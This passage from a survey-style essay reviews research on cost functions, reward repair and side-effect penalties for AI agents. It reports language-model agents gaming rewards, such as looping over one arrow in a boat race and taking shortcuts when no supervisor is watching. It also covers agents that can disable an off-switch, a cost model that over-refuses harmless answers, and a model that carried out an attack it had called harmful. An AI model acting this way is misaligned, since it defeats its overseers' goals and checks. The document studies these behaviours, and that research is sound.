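The penalty made the agents slightly less helpful overall, but it halved the number of harmful favours and increased the number of harmless ones. A general reluctance to help would have reduced both. Another language model identified the favours, and software tests were used to determine whether each had done harm. The result comes from a single model, GPT-6-Luna, and depends on having tests for the absent team's software. A designer with those tests would already know a good deal about the cost.

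### Repairing a reward from comparisons

Comparisons spare people from putting a number on each harm. In October 2025, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used them to correct a proxy reward instead of learning a new reward from scratch. The corrected reward is

r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the next state and g is a correction that a neural network learns. If the proxy never understates the true reward, the right correction is never positive, and −g is a cost function.

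In each round, the agent trains on the current reward. Somebody then compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may come from simple rules or past practice. The standard *Bradley–Terry* model gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B as

1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the total reward. Suppose a person prefers the 40-point detour to the 46-point trip through the vase. The network could account for this by raising the reward of the detour or by lowering that of the trip through the vase. Two extra terms in the training objective favour lowering it, because they keep g near zero for behaviour that people preferred and for pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. If g lowers the trip through the vase by 8.2 points, the observed preference has a probability of 90%.

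Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, highway traffic and watering tomatoes. A program generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. In all four tasks, the final agent did at least as well as agents trained with any alternative method, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. In every task except traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative at some stage of training. It outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks.

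The repair was not always complete. When an insulin agent trained on the repaired reward for longer than usual, its true performance eventually fell. The researchers also proved that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes that the comparisons contain no errors. Real people would find the comparisons demanding because they would have to judge complete runs, and a single insulin run contains 5,760 decisions.

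### The AI Safety Gridworlds

The tomato task comes from the AI Safety Gridworlds of Leike and colleagues, a benchmark of nine small rooms. In four of them, the visible reward already measures what the designers want, and the difficulty lies in avoiding water, coping with a changed layout, dealing with a possibly hostile agent, or leaving alone a drink that makes later actions random. In the other five, the visible reward leaves out something that the hidden score counts:

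- **Side effects.** This is the room where the agent has to push a box out of its way.
- **Absent supervisor.** A shortcut always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present.
- **Boat race.** The agent earns visible reward for crossing arrows on a track, while the hidden score measures progress round the track.
- **Tomato watering.** The agent can change its own view of the room so that dry tomatoes look watered.
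- **Off-switch.** The agent can disable a mechanism that sometimes shuts it down.

In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of these rooms. The models received the grid and a list of possible actions but no description of the goal. A program calculated both scores, and the table gives the average visible reward followed by the average hidden score:

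| Model | Side effects | Absent supervisor | Boat race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4, 28.5 | 14.8, 0.4 | −19.0, −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2, 34.8 | 28.1, 13.4 | 9.4, 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4, 34.1 | 22.5, 5.4 | −19.9, −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3, 22.8 | 25.8, 12.3 | 24.1, 48.4 |

In Çağatan and Zhao's version of the side-effects room, the average gap was between 6.4 and 9.5, which they do not regard as large. If their version keeps the original penalties of 5 and 10, a gap of this size means that every model left the box against a wall or in a corner in most episodes.

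A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well in the off-switch room, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the shutdown mechanism for an object to collect. Ambiguous instructions explain some of the poor scores. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0.

The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible reward in four of the rooms. Before training, these models did badly on both the visible and hidden scores. Afterwards, the largest earned about 40 visible points with an absent supervisor but only about 25 hidden ones. In the boat race it learned to step back and forth over one arrow, which earned it about 22 visible points and a hidden score near zero. A longer memory, finer-grained credit for individual steps and prompts that encouraged exploration did not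 fix the problem.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to poor exploration, because the models settled on a rewarding habit before they found the safe one. Poor exploration can explain only part of the problem, since the shortcut earns more visible reward than the safe path when no supervisor is present, and even an agent that explored perfectly would take it. In the boat race, the model that completed laps earned 24.1 visible points, only slightly more than the 22 from stepping back and forth. An agent in these rooms needs another signal about what the designer wants.

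### One-bit warnings

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, added a very small signal of this kind in April 2026. After each step, a program that knows the hidden score tells a language model whether the step was dangerous, but not why or by how much. The model works in rounds:

1. It plans and carries out three attempts at the task.
2. It reviews the attempts, the visible rewards and any warnings.
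3. It writes a set of rules for itself, which is all it remembers in the next round.

After three rounds in a version of the side-effects room, one of the rules was "X cells are directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous". X marks the box, which ends up in a corner if the agent pushes it from that side. Gallego compared this method with a model that reviewed only its rewards and with one that followed a fixed instruction. The table gives the median hidden score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 over three repetitions:

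| Room | Warnings and reward | Reward only | Fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 43 | 35 | 38 |
| Off-switch | 42 | 38 | 38 |
| Absent supervisor | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Drink that randomises actions | 44 | 44 | −4 |

When the model was given warnings, its median run in the last round triggered none in any of the five rooms. It still did not always do the task well. A safe run in the absent-supervisor room can score 41, but Claude's median was 25. Gallego writes in the discussion that both tested models scored 41, but only the other one, Gemini 3 Flash, did. One warning for a whole attempt worked as well as one for each step, though learning sometimes took an extra round. The method also eliminated warnings in five written scenarios, including a database migration.

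Gallego concludes that reviewing rewards alone makes reward hacking worse. The boat race is weak evidence for this, because the reward-only model lost visible reward as well as hidden reward. It earned −5, compared with 10 for going round the track, so it failed to exploit the visible reward. The side-effects room is clearer evidence, since the reward-only model earned two more visible points than the safe model but eight fewer hidden points.

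When half of all harmless steps triggered a false warning, the mean hidden score across the rooms fell by 15%. The absent-supervisor room was much more sensitive, and its score fell from 41 to 17 when a fifth of harmless steps triggered warnings. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which matter more when people may not recognise the harm. Because warnings arrive only after a dangerous step, this way of learning suits simulators better than real rooms with breakable objects.

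### Cost models for language models

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Safe RLHF (2024) adds a *cost model* that scores harmfulness. It learns from people's judgements of which answer is more harmful and whether each answer is safe. Training then maximises the average reward while adjusting the multiplier λ to keep the average cost below a limit d.

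Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues criticised the cost model in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* in October 2025. They first objected that comparing two harmless answers forces one to be assigned a higher cost. Possible comparisons also far outnumber labels. Five answers to one question have five labels but ten possible pairs, and 20 answers have 190.

A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Suppose four of five answers are safe, all five start with a score of 0, and a positive score means "unsafe". Three comparisons with safer answers push the riskiest safe answer's score up, while its comparison with the unsafe answer and its own "safe" label push it down. Under the usual training objective, with comparisons and labels weighted equally, all five pushes are equally strong at the start, so the score becomes positive and wrongly marks the answer as unsafe. Further training could correct the mistake,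 because scores of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 1 satisfy every comparison and label. Comparisons therefore make such errors likely in a partly trained model, but not inevitable.

The second objection is that the scores depend on alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer recommends calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model gave this harmless answer a score of 0.80 and classed it as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a public set of 450 questions that mixes harmful requests with innocent ones containing words that sound dangerous. The cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32 out of 1 on answers from two language models, while human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92.

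Their replacement learns only from labels. People marked 2,500 pairs of questions and answers as safe or unsafe, and a language model learned to predict the marks. It scored 0.91 and 0.96 on XSTest. The replacement also uses a fixed λ and trains the language model to maximise

average reward − λ max(0, average cost − d)

so there is no penalty while the average cost stays below the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, breaking the limit can never gain more than R. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than R/λ would therefore lose more than it gained, and a large enough λ keeps the best policy's violation as small as the designer likes.

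The guarantee is weaker than the word "certifiable" suggests. Like any soft limit, it applies only to the average cost, and only to the cost that the learned model predicts. Pandit and colleagues also chose a moderate λ by experiment, without calculating R, and training may not find the best policy.

Human experts checked which answers each cost model had accepted as safe, for 1,000 questions put to each of two language models:

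| Answers from | Cost model | Accepted as safe | Actually safe | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Safe RLHF | Replacement | 786 | 714 | 72 |
| Replacement | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 | 13 |
| Replacement | Replacement | 898 | 842 | 56 |

The replacement accepted many more safe answers, but also more unsafe ones. Between 91% and 94% of the answers each cost model accepted were safe, so the main improvement was a large reduction in false alarms.

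People also compared the two language models' answers to 1,172 questions. Counting ties as half, they preferred the replacement for harmlessness 59.5% of the time and for helpfulness 54.4% of the time. On 120 questions designed to trick a model into giving harmful help, the number of safe answers rose from 22 to 106. However, the judge appears to have been the replacement's own cost model, which the language model had been trained to satisfy. If that cost model fails to detect a kind of harm, neither the training nor the test will catch it.

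## Why costs that reflect human values are hard to approximate

Several cost functions can explain the same demonstrations, learned cost models make mistakes, and a small amount of data is weak evidence about rare harms. Better methods and more data would help with some of these problems. But even with unlimited data, the designer would have to decide what to compare an action with and whose opinion counts, and some harms would never appear in the data.

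### The point of comparison

Taylor defines an action's cost as the amount by which its expected true utility falls below that of doing nothing. This definition suits the room with the vase, where a robot that stands still harms nobody, but it fails in a moving car. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If a penalty compares the agent's actions with that crash, the agent can spill coffee all over the car without penalty. Taylor's formula has the same problem. Suppose the crash has a utility of −1,000 and clipping a parked car has a utility of −50. Clipping the parked car is better than doing nothing, so its cost is zero and no budget forbids it.

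Sometimes it is unclear what doing nothing means. A trading program that switches off might cancel its open orders or leave them in the market, with very different results. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the right default is often not obvious. It still defends using one, arguing that bad outcomes that would have happened anyway are not the agent's side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. That is a reasonable definition of a side effect, but people may care about more than what the agent causes. If a kitchen robot stands by while a pan catches fire, whether its owners blame it depends on whether watching the pan was its job.

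*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports that Kosoy proposed another baseline in 2021, the expected performance of an agent that always hands its decisions to a human. With this baseline, the cost can include damage that Taylor's definition misses. When the vase is worth only 4, the short route leaves the household at 6 and has zero cost under Taylor's definition. A person would have taken the long route and left the household at 9 (ignoring the person's own effort), so the short route has a cost of 3 under Kosoy's baseline. However, the baseline will be low if the person is careless.

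*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for harm relative to a reference action, which the designer either specifies or takes from a baseline policy. The choice matters because surgery on a patient with an early-stage disease may look harmful compared with a less invasive treatment but beneficial compared with no treatment.

The best reply is the quantilizer theorem, which holds for every non-negative cost function and therefore for all of these baselines, so the designer can apply it without choosing one. However, the theorem limits the agent's average cost to a multiple of the average cost of people's own behaviour, which depends on the baseline. If people's trips have an average cost of 0.1 under one baseline and 3 under another, the limit for a 0.1-quantilizer is 1 under the first and 30 under the second. The designer still has to choose a baseline to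 know whether the limit is acceptable.

### Remote effects that cancel out

Small actions can have large and distant consequences. Suppose each trip a person makes across the room shifts the household's day by a few seconds. Through a long chain of accidents, half of these trips lead to 1,000 units of good and half to 1,000 units of harm. The average net effect is zero, but a cost function counts only the harm, so the average cost of a trip is 500.

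Taylor worried that a quantilizer might keep most of this harm and lose the benefit. If every trip in the best-scoring tenth is harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer does 1,000 units of harm each time, while a robot that imitated the household would do no net harm. The theorem allows this because its limit is ten times the average cost, or 5,000. Carey's version allows for unrecorded benefits but is no more helpful, because a ceiling of 1,000 on those benefits weakens the guarantee by a further 9,000.

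This happens only if the proxy reward favours the harmful trips. If the reward counts only deliveries and steps, it is probably unrelated to the remote effects. About half of the best-scoring trips will then turn out well and half badly, so the effects will still cancel.

This reply weakens as the agent gets better at prediction. Taylor had in mind a superintelligence that could tell which ordinary actions would turn out well. If its job were to make money, it would give the highest rank to actions whose distant consequences make money, and those consequences could be bad for people in other ways. A designer could reduce the danger by counting only money made in the next few minutes, but that would rule out most long-term work.

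The size of the cost also depends on whose expectations enter Taylor's formula. Every trip has an expected effect of zero, and so a cost of zero, for a person who cannot foresee the remote effects, while half of the trips have a cost of 1,000 for a perfect forecaster. A household that looks harmless given what it knows can therefore look dangerous given what the agent knows. Taylor left open how serious the problem is in practice and whether some technique could cut off the remote effects.

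### Harms that people never come near

People's behavior reveals what they value only when they have some reason to act differently. An intact vase in a busy room is evidence that people care about it, because careless people would probably have broken it by now. But suppose there is asbestos behind a wall panel that nobody has had a reason to open. The panel would be intact whether or not people cared about the asbestos, so its condition doesn't show whether they do.

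People may also avoid a harm only because they cannot cause it. For example, no office worker sends 50,000 personal emails in an hour, because nobody can type that fast. Constraint inference relies on better paths that the demonstrator could have taken but chose not to. It therefore cannot be used to infer an email limit from the worker's behavior, even though an agent that can write emails that fast needs one.

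Methods that bound the cost handle these cases better than methods that estimate it. If people never open the panel, a quantilizer never opens it either, even if no one knows about the asbestos. But the quantilizer also avoids every harmless thing that people have never done. The agent could instead ask for permission, as Zhang and colleagues' agent does before changing anything it is unsure about. This works if the agent's model includes the panel and the person who answers knows what is behind it.

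### Which costs to guard against

Training an agent to satisfy Taylor's constraint is hard because the constraint covers every possible cost. In a comment on Taylor's 2015 post, a reader objected that the general problem seems to have no efficient algorithm. Even if some neural network could act as a good quantilizer, the designer would not have a score to train it on. The reader suggested guarding only against costs that a program can learn and compute efficiently. The designer could then train the agent and the cost function against each other, much as existing methods for learning from demonstrations do.

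A reply pointed out that sampling from the base distribution already works if q is not too small. It takes about 1/q samples, or about a million per decision when q = 0.000001. The reader answered that the hard case is an agent that has to search for good actions because sampling would be too slow.

The reply also proposed a betting game. One program acts, and another bets on whether an action came from the agent or from the base distribution. One way to set the odds shows how the game works. Let the bettor stake c(a) on action a, winning c(a) if the action came from the agent and losing c(a)/q if it came from the base distribution. Over one action from each source, the expected profit is

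Σₐ P(a) c(a) − (1/q) Σₐ base(a) c(a)

Taylor's constraint requires that a bettor's profit never be positive, so the bettor's stakes are equivalent to a cost function. If no possible bettor can make a profit, the agent satisfies the constraint without anyone having to learn the true cost.

But a real bettor is a program with limited abilities, so, as the reader noted, the game covers only costs that the bettor can learn. Suppose people choose a certain kind of harmful action once in a million times and the agent chooses it every time. With q = 0.1, a bettor that recognises these actions can stake 1 on each and nothing on other actions, for a profit of almost 1 per round. A bettor that cannot tell them from ordinary actions has to stake the same amount on both. If it stakes 1, it wins 1 on the agent's action and loses 10 on the ordinary one, so it does better not to bet, and the agent passes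 the test.

Training can make such blind spots worse. If harmful actions earn a higher proxy reward, the agent has an incentive to find the ones the bettor misses. The designer therefore has to choose between a guarantee that covers every cost but limits optimisation to what sampling can provide, and a more powerful search whose guarantee covers only the harms the bettor can recognise. A stronger bettor narrows this gap in coverage, provided its ability keeps up with the agent's.

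### People who want different things

When demonstrators have different preferences, a method that assumes a single set of preferences can mistake taste for a limit. In May 2026, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to separate the two. They simulated two kinds of walker crossing a small grid. One kind preferred grass and the other preferred rocks, but neither could enter water. The algorithm received 20 paths, ten from each kind, without labels. It repeated three steps:

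1. Estimate which kind of walker produced each path.
2. Fit a separate set of preferences to each kind.
3. Forbid squares that nobody visited, as long as each addition makes the paths as a whole sufficiently more likely.

On a grid of 25 squares, its map of forbidden squares had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each map marks every square as either forbidden or permitted, these errors amount to about 0.7, 6 and 9 wrong squares.

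Telling the two kinds of walker apart explains little of this improvement. Shah and colleagues also ran their algorithm with only one set of preferences for everyone, and compared the two versions over 50 sets of paths:

| | One set of preferences | Two sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0267 | 0.0233 |
| Share of forbidden squares found | 93.5% | 95.5% |
| Share of marked squares that were truly forbidden | 85.7% | 86.9% |

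The version with two sets explained the paths slightly better, but the differences in the table are small compared with the variation between sets of paths. The algorithm also marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither kind of walker had gone there. The designer must specify the number of kinds of walker in advance, and the method finds only hard limits.

The experiment is also easier than a case where people disagree, because the walkers could not enter the water and so did not have to agree that entering it was wrong. In a real household, most people might walk around the vase while one person walks through it. The algorithm considers only places that nobody has visited as possible limits, so one careless person is enough to exclude the vase.

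Separating limits from preferences makes more sense where people already accept a common set of rules. Shah and colleagues suggest cancer treatment as an example. The same toxicity limits apply to all patients, but some would accept severe side effects to live longer and others would not. Each patient could then have their own reward within the shared limits.

This solution does not work when one action affects several people who disagree, because even perfect knowledge of what each person wants does not determine how to combine their losses into one cost. Suppose the vase is worth 20 points to one of five housemates and nothing to the others, the short route saves six points, and the robot subtracts the cost from its reward. If the cost is the average loss, it is 4, and the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. If the cost is the largest loss to any one person, it is 20, and the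 robot goes around the vase.

### Penalising change in general

The main way around these problems is to penalise change without learning which changes people mind. A broken vase is usually bad because it prevents people from doing something later. The agent can therefore treat the loss of future options as a cost, whatever they are.

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, counts the states that an action puts out of reach. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, this is the probability of ever getting there under the best policy for doing so. Another version also discounts for the number of steps. The penalty for being in state s instead of a baseline state s′ is

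d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max{0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)}

where |S| is the number of states. The agent then trains on its reward minus β times this penalty, where β is a weight that the designer chooses.

Suppose a vase stands on B1 in the eight-square room, and the robot breaks it by stepping there. The robot can be on any of seven squares with the vase intact or any of eight with the vase broken, which makes 15 states. The robot can reach all 15 while the vase stands, but only eight after it breaks. The penalty is the fraction of states lost, 7/15 or about 0.47, and calculating it doesn't require telling the robot that vases matter. The direct path saves two steps, so if the penalty applies once, the detour is better for any β above 4.3.

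The measure also accounts for how much the robot breaks. With a second vase on C1, there are 28 states. Breaking one vase puts 13 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.46, and breaking both puts 20 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.71. An older method penalised the robot according to whether it could still return to the baseline state. With that method, breaking one vase already incurs the maximum penalty, so breaking the other adds nothing to it.

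*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the list of states with a set of n auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the agent the reward

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most that the agent could go on to earn from goal i after taking action a. In the room with one vase, suppose one auxiliary goal pays 10 for a standing vase and another pays 10 for reaching D1. Breaking the vase reduces the first from 10 to 0 and, ignoring small differences in timing, leaves the second unchanged. The average change is 5, so any λ above 0.4 makes the detour worthwhile. Because the formula uses absolute differences, it also penalises the agent for gaining abilities, such as by picking up a key to a locked cupboard.

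### Tests of the two penalties

In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared both penalties in small grid rooms and found that the baseline strongly affected the agents' behaviour. In one room, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi towards a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either penalty took the sushi off the belt, because a customer eating it is an irreversible change. In another room, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt before it fell off. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken without them.

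Both problems disappeared with a *stepwise* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. The agent must also predict what will follow from each action, so that the penalty covers delayed effects. With this baseline, both penalties performed well in all three main test rooms, including the one where the agent must avoid pushing a box into a corner. However, the researchers chose β for each room using the hidden performance score, which a real designer would not have.

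Relative reachability is impractical in large environments because it compares every pair of states. Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns, while a hidden score measured how much it disturbed green patterns that the reward ignored. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network produced from images recorded during random exploration. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

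| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state did better on side effects in the second and third tasks. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, that penalty usually left the agent wandering without any reward. When the penalty's weight, λ, was too high, the agent stopped moving. The experiment does not test whether inaction is a good baseline, because the hidden score itself compared the green patterns with what would have happened without the agent.

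### How values come back in

The stepwise baseline has its own problem, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrated in 2020 with an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized for this predicted damage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

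They therefore recommend the older baseline, a world in which the agent never acted. But that baseline led some agents to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Closing the door and returning the vase both undo an effect of the agent's own actions, and neither baseline contains the information that people want only the first.

Choosing what to include in a state also involves value judgments. Suppose the box in the eight-square room comes with a strip of packing wrap that has one unpopped bubble. With one vase, there are now 30 states. Popping the bubble puts 15 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.50, while breaking the vase puts 14 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.47. The robot would therefore choose breaking the vase over popping the bubble. If the model leaves out the vase, breaking it carries no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value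 being able to reach it, and learning the weights from human feedback. This would fix the example, but the designer would still have to learn people's values.

Some designers put values directly into the baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to text games with no "do nothing" action by using the action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline.

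The approach still requires a designer to specify far less than a list of every possible harm would. Turner and colleagues were surprised that a single auxiliary goal worked so well in SafeLife. They suspect that destroying things reduces an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so preserving its ability to achieve almost any one of them helps preserve its ability to achieve the true goal. This is plausible for broken equipment, but less so for harms that don't reduce what the agent can achieve. For example, a robot that reads somebody's diary and puts it back can still reach the same places and move the same objects.

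A penalty on change can also prevent an agent from helping. Tong, Lu and colleagues (*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, 2025) based a test on a Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent's reward counted only how quickly it reached a goal, and a vat stood in its way. Some agents also had a penalty for side effects, based on randomly generated goals. Others had an additional empathy term, which used the agent's own estimates of value to judge the other person's position. An agent that stepped into a vat stayed trapped, so it learned that being in one was bad.

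| Agent trained on | Empty vat left intact | Occupied vat left intact | Person rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.8% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Task reward and penalty | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Task reward, penalty and empathy | 99.2% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The first agent saved the person by accident, because smashing the vat was a shortcut. When the researchers moved the occupied vat off the shortest path, this agent never rescued the person, while the agent with all three terms still did so 99.8% of the time. The penalty protected the vat as intended, but the person was already trapped, so leaving them there changed nothing. The agent prioritized the person over the vat only after the researchers added a term for another person's welfare.

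A model that can recognise a harm may still cause it, so recognising a cost does not ensure that the cost limits the model's behaviour. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in simulated replays of a UK AI Security Institute testing incident, Mythos 5 often carried out an attack that it called harmful when they asked about it separately.
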